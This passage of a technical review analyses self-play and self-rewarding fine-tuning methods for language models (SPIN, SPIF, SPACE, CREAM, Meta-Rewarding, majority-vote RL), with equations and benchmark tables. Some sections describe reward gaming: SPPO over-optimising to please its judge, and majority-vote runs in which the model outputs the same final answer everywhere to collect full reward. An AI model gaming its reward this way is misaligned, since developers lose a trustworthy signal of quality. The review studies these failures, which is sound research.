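| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

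SPIN peaks at iteration 2 in both experiments, then drops by 0.76 points in one and 0.52 in the other. These declines are small, and the tables give no margins of error. Scores on single tests moved much more. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell from 38.29 to 32.85, rose to 40.26, then fell to 34.87. The original SPIN models also dropped almost six points on GSM8K at iteration 1 in the leaderboard results, so the swings are probably not specific to one laboratory.

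*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, an earlier paper by a separate group (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024), examined SPIN's practice of keeping the previous round's pairs, which mixes rejected answers from the last two versions of the model. In experiments with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the group found that this mixing was needed for stability. SPIN's original results therefore came from a version that already included a stabiliser.

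Older answers help because adversarial training tends to cycle between behaviours. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate network, the discriminator, to tell a model's answers from human ones, and names two common failures, mode cycling and discriminator forgetting. In mode cycling, the model abandons one kind of output for another and later returns to the first. In discriminator forgetting, the discriminator can no longer recognise faults that have stopped appearing in its training data. SPIN has no separate discriminator, but its model could also return to older mistakes if every rejected answer came from the latest model, since nothing would then discourage them.

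Alami and colleagues tried two further remedies. One, fictitious play, draws the rejected answers equally from all earlier versions of the model, and it looked promising from the third iteration on. The other adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it helped on some tasks. That penalty also changes what the loop converges to. With $\lambda=1$ and equal weight on the previous and the starting model, the exact update would converge to a blend of the demonstrations and the starting model, with two thirds of the weight on the demonstrations.

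### A loss that measures only the gap

Wang and colleagues trace the instability to the SPIN loss, which depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the demonstration and the model's answer. If the model improves until its answer is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the parameters are. The loss is then always $\log 2$, and the pair contributes no gradient. In both papers, they conclude that any model is then optimal, so the next round could produce any model.

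That conclusion holds only when the two answers agree word for word, which long answers almost never do. Even when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, most pairs contain two different answers. Favouring either one then raises the average loss, by the symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2.

As the model approaches the demonstrators' behaviour, the useful training signal shrinks, but the random variation between samples stays almost as large. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the demonstrators give the first one 70% of the time. If the model gives it 50% of the time, then among 100 pairs of a demonstration and a model answer, on average 35 favour the first answer, 15 favour the second and 50 contain the same answer twice. The surplus of 20 pairs moves the model in the right direction. Once the model gives the first answer 69% of the time, about 21.7 pairs favour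 the first answer and 20.7 the second. The surplus has fallen to one pair, a twentieth of its earlier size, so with one demonstration for each prompt, training can easily follow the random variation instead.

SFT's training signal also fades near its target, but the SPIN loss, like DPO's, can improve even while both answers become less probable. Suppose the demonstration's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the model's own answer falls from 0.4 to 0.05. At $\lambda=1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22. But the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.4 to 0.85, and the training pair provides no information about whether those answers are any good.

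Researchers who study DPO call this likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that it can be catastrophic even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers, though the paper says displacement is not always a problem. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between keeping the preferred answer probable and widening the gap between it and the rejected answer.

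Wang and colleagues observed displacement in SPIN's first round. The implicit rewards of the demonstrations and of the model's answers both fell, and the gap grew only because the rewards of the model's answers fell faster. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a gradual loss of the ability to write good answers. But Mistral-7B's average benchmark score hardly changed in that round, so the benchmarks don't show such a loss. A model can become less likely to produce one exact wording and still write an equally good answer.

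The T-SPIN paper reports a related mismatch. After one more round, the demonstration had a higher implicit reward than the model's answer but a lower log-probability in nearly half of the samples. This is partly expected, because the rejected answers are sampled from the model and so start out fairly probable, while a demonstration may be something the model would rarely write. If training raises a demonstration's log-probability from −150 to −140 and lowers the other answer's from −80 to −95, the demonstration has the higher reward but remains far less likely. One round may therefore cover little of the distance between them, and a growing reward gap is a poor measure of progress.

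### When the demonstration is no better

SPIN also treats the demonstration as better than the model's answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, argue that for many prompts the demonstration is about as good as the model's answer, or worse in some respects. The preference label is then misleading, and the implicit reward can overfit to incidental differences between the two answers.

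The second-round pair for the Southampton question, in which the model's fuller answer had to be treated as the worse one, fits this description. Training could lower the loss by penalising useful additions, such as the mention of cycling, or by shortening answers. Accidental differences may cancel out across many prompts, but if the demonstrations are consistently shorter or vaguer than the model's answers, the model will learn to write shorter or vaguer answers.

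As the model improves, more of the demonstrations are worse than its own answers, and a stronger starting model has this problem from the first round. Li and colleagues don't measure how many of their demonstrations are worse than the model's answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Better optimisation would not remove the problem, because the training objective is to match the demonstrations, including the poor ones.

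### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

Li and colleagues analyse SPIN with tools from imitation learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system copies an expert's behaviour without seeing any rewards. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains directly on what the expert did, as SFT does. Adversarial imitation learning sets up a game instead. One player chooses a reward $r$ that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other adjusts the learner (the policy) to earn as much of that reward as possible:

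$$\max_r\,\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\psi(r).$$

Chen and colleagues had already described SPIN as a game between two versions of a model. Li and colleagues add a penalty on the reward, $\psi(r)$, which determines which distance between model and demonstrations the game minimises. A hard limit on the size of the reward gives the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A penalty on the squared reward gives a version of the $\chi^2$ divergence, which weighs squared differences. SPIN with the logistic loss minimises KL divergence and puts no limit on the reward, $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, which training can make arbitrarily large.

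Their main theorem concerns the duality gap, a measure of how much either player could still gain by changing strategy while the other stood still. After $K$ rounds, this gap is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt K},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, and $D$ and $B$ measure how far the policy and the reward could start from their targets. If $R_{\max}$ doubles, the bound quadruples, and it takes 16 times as many rounds to bring it back down. Part of this is a change of units, since the gap is itself measured in reward. In terms of total variation distance, the bound only doubles and the number of rounds grows fourfold.

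With no limit on the reward, the bound becomes infinite and guarantees nothing, but this doesn't prove that SPIN diverges. The theorem also applies to a linear loss, not the logistic loss that SPIN uses in practice. It covers the average of all the models produced during training, while developers normally keep the last one. Like Theorem 5.2, it assumes that the network can represent the target.

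In an appendix, however, Li and colleagues prove that if logistic SPIN finds the exact optimum in every round and $\lambda$ is at least one, each round multiplies $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ by at most $1-1/\lambda$, the same multiplier as in the exact update. This bound doesn't involve $R_{\max}$, so an unbounded reward does not by itself make exact SPIN unstable. The instability must come from conditions the result doesn't cover, namely limited data, incomplete optimisation and values of $\lambda$ below one, such as the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used in their first three rounds.

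### SPIF, which gives the reward a limit

The repair that Li and colleagues propose, self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF), replaces SPIN's logistic loss with squared errors. With $r=\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$ as before, its loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_{\theta_t}}\Big[\big(r(x,y')+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta_t}}\Big)^2\right].$$

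The first term draws the reward of each demonstration towards $1/c$, the second draws the reward of each model answer towards $-1/c$, and the third penalises any change in an answer's probability, with strength $\zeta$. Overshooting a target now costs as much as falling short of it. Without the third term, the best reward for an answer is

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)},$$

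which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 2. An answer three times as common among the demonstrations as in the model's output then has an optimal reward of 0.25, and one a thousand times as common has 0.499. Under SPIN the corresponding values are 1.10 and 6.91, and they keep growing with the ratio.

The clearest evidence of a difference is in the gradient norms, which measure how strongly the loss pushes on the parameters at each step. During SPIN training the norm started near $10^4$ and quickly fell to about $10^{-4}$, while during SPIF training it mostly stayed between $10^1$ and $10^2$.

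The gradient's collapse by eight orders of magnitude likely means that SPIN had separated its training pairs so thoroughly that they contributed almost nothing to further training, even if the model's answers still differed considerably from the demonstrations. The logistic loss flattens when the reward gap within a pair becomes very wide, and a gap of about 19 would be enough to reduce the pair's influence by that factor. Li and colleagues also found that SPIN's rewards were much larger than SPIF's. Convergence between the model and the demonstrations is a less likely explanation, because noisy pairs would still produce sizeable gradients at that point.

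Large gradients don't always cause large changes to the model, because common optimisers rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. The gradient norms show that SPIN's signal is uneven, but they don't measure how much damage this does.

It is also uncertain how much of SPIF's benefit comes from the bounded reward. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 would require an answer's log-probability to change by 500. The third term heavily penalizes such a large change, and with $\zeta$ also at 0.001, the best compromise is a change of roughly one. The penalty may therefore restrain the model more than the bound on the reward does. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B's average over four tests after three rounds was 66.04 instead of 66.67, still well above SPIN's 64.78, so the penalty cannot explain all of the benefit.

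### SPACE and T-SPIN

SPACE keeps a logistic loss but judges each answer separately. It is based on noise contrastive estimation, a statistical method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones. With equal numbers of demonstrations and model answers, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\Big)+\log\sigma\!\Big(-\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\Big)\right].$$

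The first part of the SPACE loss decreases as the demonstration's probability rises, and the second decreases as the probability of the model's answer falls. If both log-probabilities drop by 2, the gap between them is unchanged and so is the SPIN loss, but the SPACE loss rises from 1.39 to 2.25. When the two answers are identical, the SPACE loss is lowest if their probability stays where it was, so the pair still discourages drift. In the Mistral-7B experiment, the implicit reward of the demonstrations rose under SPACE instead of falling.

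Wang and colleagues prove that a model that exactly minimises this loss matches the demonstrations, and that a model that already matches them stays there. SPIN with $\lambda=1$ has both properties under the same idealised conditions, although the paper presents them as an advantage over SPIN. The case for SPACE rests on its behaviour with limited samples, where its results are good. Its average score rose in every round. By iteration 4 it had reached 46.02 on GSM8K, compared with 34.70 for SPIN. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, it had reached 35.90, compared with 25.73 for SPIN.

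T-SPIN takes a different approach and adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model wrote before any self-play. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

with $\alpha=1$ and, after the first round, $w=0.1$. The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest model's answer, and the second ranks the latest answer above the initial one. Even if the latest answers become indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the comparison with the initial model still gives training a direction. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so it compares the probabilities themselves and not their changes since the last round. This removes the mismatch between an answer's reward and its probability.

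In an ablation of T-SPIN without the comparison to the initial model, Zephyr-7B's average score fell to 39.45 at iteration 1, then rose to 41.79 by iteration 4. SPIN finished at 40.62 and full T-SPIN at 43.47, so both of T-SPIN's changes to SPIN seem to help.

But without the reference model, T-SPIN in theory loses the fixed point at the demonstrations. For a model that already matches the demonstrations, the same symmetry argument shows that the first term of the loss is lowest when there is no gap between the two answers. In SPIN, no gap means no change in probability, but in T-SPIN it means that all answers are equally probable. A model giving three answers 20%, 70% and 10% of the time would therefore be pushed towards giving each a third of the time. The second term has a tenth of the weight and will not generally offset this push. However, T-SPIN's training apparently stops too early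 for this to matter.

### Three rounds of SPIN and plain SFT

Li and colleagues also compared the methods on two more recent models from the Qwen3 family and on a Mistral-7B model. They used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, three rounds of self-play and five random seeds. The table averages their results on the four tests they report, ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

| Model | Start | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
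|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIN and SFT scored within 0.2 points of each other on all three models. SPIN did better on GSM8K, with 86.31% against SFT's 85.67% for Qwen3-4B and 39.13% against 36.94% for Mistral-7B. These gains are modest for three rounds of generating and training. In the SPACE experiments, a single round took about four hours on eight H100 processors.

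The comparison does not directly test the original claim that SPIN helps after SFT on the same data has stopped helping, because self-play started from the base models. The T-SPIN experiments come closer, because zephyr-7b-sft-full had already been trained on UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues had found that further SFT made this model slightly worse, but Wang and colleagues found that SFT on the full 200,000 examples raised its average from 38.56 to 42.01, with almost all of the gain on GSM8K and IFEval. With only 50,000 examples, SFT reached 40.65, almost the same as SPIN's 40.62 after five rounds on that amount of data. SPIN's advantage over SFT thus depends on the tests and the training settings, and may be small.

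The stronger claim for the repaired methods is that they can outperform SFT with fewer demonstrations. T-SPIN with 50,000 demonstrations averaged 42.56 across ten tests after two rounds, ahead of SFT with 200,000. That lead comes entirely from IFEval, where T-SPIN scored 26.98 and SFT 19.31. SFT averaged slightly higher on the other nine tests, 44.53 against 44.29, though T-SPIN overtook it in later rounds. Wang and colleagues report a similar result on Mistral-7B, where SPACE with 50,000 demonstrations beat SFT with 200,000, and SFT gained little from additional data.

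SPACE's lead over SPIN was smaller when Li and colleagues compared the two methods. On the four tests they used, SPACE led by 1.1 points after three rounds in the original Mistral-7B experiment, but by only 0.3 to 0.9 points in theirs. Outside researchers have not tested SPIF in this way.

These comparisons also don't establish which method stays stable longest. Over three rounds in Li and colleagues' experiments, SPIN's average score kept rising on two models and fell by less than 0.1 points on the third model, despite the collapsing gradients. They extended training to six rounds only for SPIF on Qwen3-4B, where the score levelled off after the third round. It is therefore unknown whether SPIN would have declined in the later rounds.

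### An unstable path to a fixed goal

In all of these failures, the demonstrations remained the preferred answers. If the model drifts away from them, the mismatch grows in the next round, which should pull it back. The swings on GSM8K seem to follow this pattern, with losses in one round and recovery in the next. Training has trouble reaching its target, but the target hasn't changed, and a better loss function or a smaller learning rate can help.

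Some declines in SPIN are sustained rather than oscillating. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, MMLU fell from 57.74 at iteration 2 to 53.59 at iteration 4, and GPQA fell in every round after the first. Over the same rounds, IFEval rose from 8.12 to 22.88. The model may have been learning from UltraChat how to respond to requests while losing knowledge that the demonstrations seldom require. This could happen even with a perfectly stable optimiser, because the demonstrations define the training goal and contain little of what MMLU and GPQA measure.

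Self-play can also fail with an outside judge. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), a separate preference model compares the model's own answers, and no demonstrations are involved. *RSPO* (2025) reports that SPPO performed best in the third of nine rounds and declined in later ones. It attributes the decline to over-optimisation, in which the model becomes better at satisfying the judge than at answering well. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model improved the results. The judge could always prefer one answer to another, but its preferences had become a worse guide to quality. This failure is closer to drift than to SPIN's difficulties, even though SPPO's judge was fixed and outside the model.

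To tell these problems apart, a developer could track the log-probability of held-out demonstrations. If it falls while the training gap grows, training is failing to move the model toward its target. If it rises while test scores fall, training is working, but the demonstrations are the wrong target for those tests. None of the SPIN experiments reports this measurement, so their benchmark declines could have either cause.

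## How self-judged loops drift

A self-judged loop has no fixed demonstrations to correct the model after a bad round. If the model starts to favour worse answers, it will reward more of them in the next round, and only a measurement from outside the loop can reveal the mistake.

### What counts as drift

Let $S$ be the average score that the loop's judge gives a model's answers, and let $Q$ be the quality of those answers by an outside measure. A loop has drifted between an earlier model $p_s$ and a later model $p_t$ if

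$$S(p_t)>S(p_s)\quad\text{while}\quad Q(p_t)\le Q(p_s).$$

Drift requires both conditions. If $S$ also stops rising, the loop has only stopped learning. If both measures fall, training is failing at its own objective.

The same judge has to supply both values of $S$, because a judge that shares its parameters with the model changes during training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains one model both to answer and to judge. After two rounds, the judge had become more generous, and its average score for answers from the same starting model had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five. Comparing each model's grades for its own answers would mix this inflation with real changes in the answers.

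The definition also depends on the choice of $Q$, and a loop can drift by one outside measure while it improves by another.

### Longer answers that people also prefer

Answer length is hard to classify under this definition. Yuan and colleagues' later models wrote much longer answers, and the researchers preferred them in blind comparisons. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* and reported AlpacaEval win rates with and without a length adjustment.

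| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-adjusted win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The plain win rate rose in every round. The adjusted rate rose in the first round and then lost most of the gain, so by this measure the later rounds look like drift. The judge in both rows was a version of GPT-4. Human preference would be a legitimate outside measure, because training cannot change the raters. If human raters also preferred the longer answers, the loop would not have drifted by that measure.

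But raters and the model's judge may both favor longer answers, in which case both scores rise because of length. One could test for this by checking how many of an answer's claims are true, which length alone does not determine. A longer answer about Southampton might add accurate details about trains and cycling, in which case the model has improved and the length adjustment understates the improvement. If it instead adds more invented percentages, the model has drifted in accuracy, even if every rater likes the result. Any claim that a loop has drifted should therefore specify the measure used.

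### Three mechanisms

Drift can begin when the judge's errors become training targets. Random errors may largely cancel out across prompts, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes, but systematic errors add up. If the judge is also the model being trained, its preferences may then shift further in the direction of those errors.

A loop can also narrow the range of answers the model samples until none of them is correct, and then even a perfect judge cannot pick a correct one.

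The remaining mechanism is that preferred and rejected answers become too alike to teach the model anything. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality gap between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B. This would stall training on its own, but it also makes the judge more likely to rank a pair wrongly. Suppose the error in the judge's comparison of two answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If one answer is really 1.8 points better, the judge will rank the pair correctly about 96% of the time. If the gap shrinks ninefold, to 0.2 points, the figure drops to 58%, which is little better than chance.

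Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems. Some make the judge more consistent or train it directly, and others change which answers it compares.

### CREAM and the consistency of successive judges

A label means very little when the judge had to choose between two equally good answers. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to identify such labels by checking whether successive versions of a model rank the same answers in the same order.

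The experiments used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about seven billion parameters, first fine-tuned on roughly 3,400 human-written examples. Models this small gave written grades so poor that performance fell in the first self-judged round. The main experiments therefore used the implicit reward, measured against the initial model.

In each round the model writes five answers to a prompt, which gives ten possible pairs. The current and previous models both rank the answers, and the consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss is then

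$$C\,\ell(g)+(1-C)\,\ell(-g),$$

where $g$ is the gap in implicit reward between the answers ranked best and worst, and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap, while this loss is lowest when $\sigma(g)=C$. With a consistency rate of 0.92, training aims for 92% confidence in the label, and with a rate of 0.5 it aims for no preference at all.

With Llama-3, the plain loop's average score on five reasoning and mathematics tests peaked at 80.99 in the first self-judged round. It then fell to 68.59 by the fifth, and its GSM8K score fell from 78.01 to 59.29. CREAM's average rose for three rounds, to 83.65, and was still 82.73 in the fifth.

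The explanation of why CREAM works is less convincing than these scores. Wang and colleagues report an initial consistency rate of 0.39, which they call acceptable. But their formula gives more weight to the reversed label whenever the rate is below one half, so training would slightly favour the answer that the current model ranked worst. The average still rose by 1.5 points in that round. If the run followed this formula, the model's own judgments can hardly explain the gain.

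The experiment with the weaker Llama-2 also suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting how far the model moves from the reference model. After two rounds, the plain loop's score had fallen from 49.35 to 40.08. With a simple penalty for moving away from the reference model, the score fell only to 48.08, and with CREAM it rose to 50.51. An external reward model, with help from the tests' own training labels, raised it to 59.35.

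### SCIR and agreement between two internal signals

CREAM compares judges across rounds, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared one model's written verdicts with its implicit DPO reward. On new pairs from a Mistral-7B model, the two signals disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third, about as often as they would by chance. The researchers also tested the written verdicts on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, where accuracy was about 50% for this model and 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

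Self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) adds a loss term that pulls the two signals together whenever one of them is confident, and it runs DPO only on pairs where both choose the same winner. It also varies the judging prompt and penalises length.

Agreement is useful evidence if the signals make different mistakes. Two independent judges that are each right 60% of the time will agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the wrong one 16% of the time, so their shared verdicts are right 69% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, their shared verdicts are still right only 60% of the time. SCIR's filter works better when its signals are independent, but its extra loss term tends to make them less so. This caused no obvious harm in the experiments, since shared verdicts were more accurate than either signal alone, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct their accuracy rose over the rounds.

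SCIR raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B from 10.81% to 24.92% in three rounds, while plain self-rewarding ended at 10.74%, about where it started. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gain had nearly stopped by the third round, when the rate rose from 34.83% to 35.02%.

It is uncertain how much of this came from consistency. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last Mistral-7B round once without the extra loss term and once without the filter. The full method gained 6.4 points in that round, and the reduced versions still gained about four. The researchers did not test removing both parts, which might have reduced the gain further. SCIR's written judge also compares answers in pairs, whereas the plain loop scored them one at a time. The SERL results suggested that this change alone may help a judge with little training.

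### Meta-Rewarding and training the judge

Yuan and colleagues hoped that grading would improve as a side effect of learning to answer, but *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* makes better grading a training goal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each of them 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the same model acts as a meta-judge. It compares the written evaluations two at a time and decides which applies the grading instructions better. The winning and losing evaluations become a DPO pair, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

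The method also limits answer length. It picks the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the preferred one and the longest answer with nearly the lowest score as the rejected one. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout.

Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.47% to 39.44%. The same loop with length control but without training the judge reached 35.49% and gained only 0.6 points in its last round. By this measure, training the judge prolonged the gains.

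The judge improved less than the answers did. Its agreement with GPT-4, measured on only 170 pairs of answers chosen by GPT-4, rose from 55.95% before training to 57.44% after four rounds. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement did not last. According to the paper, this was because the model's answers had become unlike the human-written ones in the test.

The meta-judge soon developed its own biases. It preferred the evaluation that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two evaluations gave the same score, it preferred the first one in 48% of cases, rising to 88%. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds, and according to the paper, position bias hindered further improvement in the third. The meta-judge had the same problem as the original judge, since nothing outside the model corrected it.

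### Temporal Self-Rewarding and pairs that stay different

The direction of each DPO update is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. They argue that if the representations converge, the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

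Their results were milder than collapse. As the quality gap shrank, the plain loop's win rate still rose in all four rounds, from 5.96% to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.0%. The theorem does not establish how soon the signal disappears, because its constant depends on the pair and the representations need not become identical in practice.

The repair keeps the preferred and rejected answers apart by taking them from different versions of the model. Each round has two stages:

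1. The current model scores its own answers and those of the initial model. Its best answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
2. The future model writes new answers. If the current model scores one of them above the previous winner, it becomes the preferred answer, and DPO trains the current model again on the revised pairs.

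Wang and colleagues ran the full method for only two rounds because each round trains two models. It reached a win rate of 29.44%, while a version without the future model reached 29.06% after four rounds. Keeping old answers as the losers therefore provides most of the benefit, although that version's gain had slowed to less than two points by the last round. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the full method's final win rate was only 0.75 points higher than the plain loop's.

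The table shows how long the gains lasted in the four sets of experiments. Llama-3 scores in the first two rows are averages over five tests, and the rest are length-adjusted win rates.

| Starting model | Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Plain | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-3 | CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
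| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Plain | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SCIR | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Plain with length control | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta-Rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Initial answers as losers | 8.73 | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 | – |

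Models trained by self-rewarding without these repairs got worse in two of the experiments and kept improving in the other two, so drift within a few rounds is not inevitable. The seed data may explain part of the difference. The judge in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments was trained on 1,871 evaluations written by GPT-4o, while the judge in the CREAM experiments was an implicit reward with no training in grading. None of these runs lasted more than five self-judged rounds, too few to show what happens over longer training.

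### Long training without labels

Reinforcement learning is a longer test because it updates the model after every small batch of prompts, and a run can include hundreds of updates. Mathematics also has a clear outside measure, the share of correct answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three rewards based on a model's confidence in *No Free Lunch* (2025). One was the self-certainty used by Intuitor. The other two rewarded low entropy, which means that the model concentrates its probability on a few options. One of these measured entropy token by token, and the other measured it over the answer the model wrote. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per update.

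Accuracy generally rose until about the 20th update and then declined, eventually falling below the starting model's. Twenty updates cover 2,560 problems, about a third of one pass through the data. Zhao and colleagues had reported clear gains for Intuitor with the same starting model and number of problems, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

The early improvement came mainly from better instruction-following, with only a small gain in reasoning. As training continued, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a reconsideration, became rarer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lower entropy makes the model less likely to reconsider its first line of reasoning. Models already trained to follow instructions started with lower entropy and gained little from these rewards.

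Majority voting worked for longer but could fail more completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several sets of problems, with 32 answers to each problem, and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. On two of the training sets, the best results matched those from training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while a run with correct answers kept improving.

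This run meets the definition of drift, because the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped as outside accuracy collapsed. Its KL divergence from the starting model jumped too. Shafayat and colleagues found that the model was producing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives another example, from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates. The model worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both. Its sampled answers to each problem all agreed, so it received the full reward.

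*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority voting sharpens a model onto its most likely answer, right or wrong. This does not fully explain the collapse, because sharpening the answers to each prompt separately would leave different problems with different answers. But the same parameters produce every answer, and a model that gives the same answer to every problem also earns the maximum reward. On hard problems, giving one answer everywhere may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

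| Model and reward | Training problems | Outside accuracy turned down after |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen base models, confidence or entropy | MATH | About 2,560 problems |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | DAPO | About 6,400 to 9,600 problems |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | MATH | More than two passes, or 24,000 problems |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | Easiest third of DAPO | No collapse in three passes, or about 17,400 problems |
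| Qwen2.5-Math, confidence or entropy | MATH | No decline during the run |

The problem counts in the first two rows are the number of updates multiplied by the number of problems per update, so they include repeats when a run makes several passes over the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models trained on MATH, so the declines are less likely to be an accident of one laboratory's setup.

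The last two rows are counter-examples, at least for the length of those runs. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised in mathematics, kept improving with the same rewards that damaged the general models. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping only the easiest problems, which they could select by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without knowing which were correct. When the majority is usually right, the reward favours correct answers for longer. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still declined on the full DAPO set, so specialisation may only delay the decline.

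Training on a very small set can also look stable because the model has almost stopped learning. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer every time to nearly every problem. That left almost no disagreement to train on, and accuracy stayed high. TTRL's gains on small test sets are therefore poor evidence that majority voting would remain safe over a large and varied supply of problems.

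### Whether a better judge would be enough

Making a judge more consistent does not necessarily prevent drift. Consistency is the easiest kind of reliability to obtain, because a model can check it without outside help, but the collapsed models were almost perfectly consistent. In CREAM, successive versions of a healthier model came to agree on 92% of answer pairs, while their rankings were at most 70% accurate. In later rounds, their agreement stayed above 80% as test scores slipped. Checking consistency can help identify unreliable labels, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both versions make.

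A more accurate judge addresses the problem more directly. When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced self-judgment with AutoJ, a separate judging model, the 13-billion-parameter version improved both the plain loop and their own method, while the smaller version did about as well as self-judgment. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, replacing self-judgment with a 34-billion-parameter reward model lowered the win rate to 24.63% after one round. The paper suggests that a bias towards length may be the cause. In the CREAM experiments, the external reward model brought Llama-3's score to 83.09 in one round, but the score then fell to 82.12.

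Even an accurate judge can become less reliable as training changes the answers it has to rank. A better judge should delay this problem, perhaps for as long as a developer wants to train. The developer still needs a measure of the current model's answers that doesn't depend on the judge to know whether the problem has been delayed long enough.

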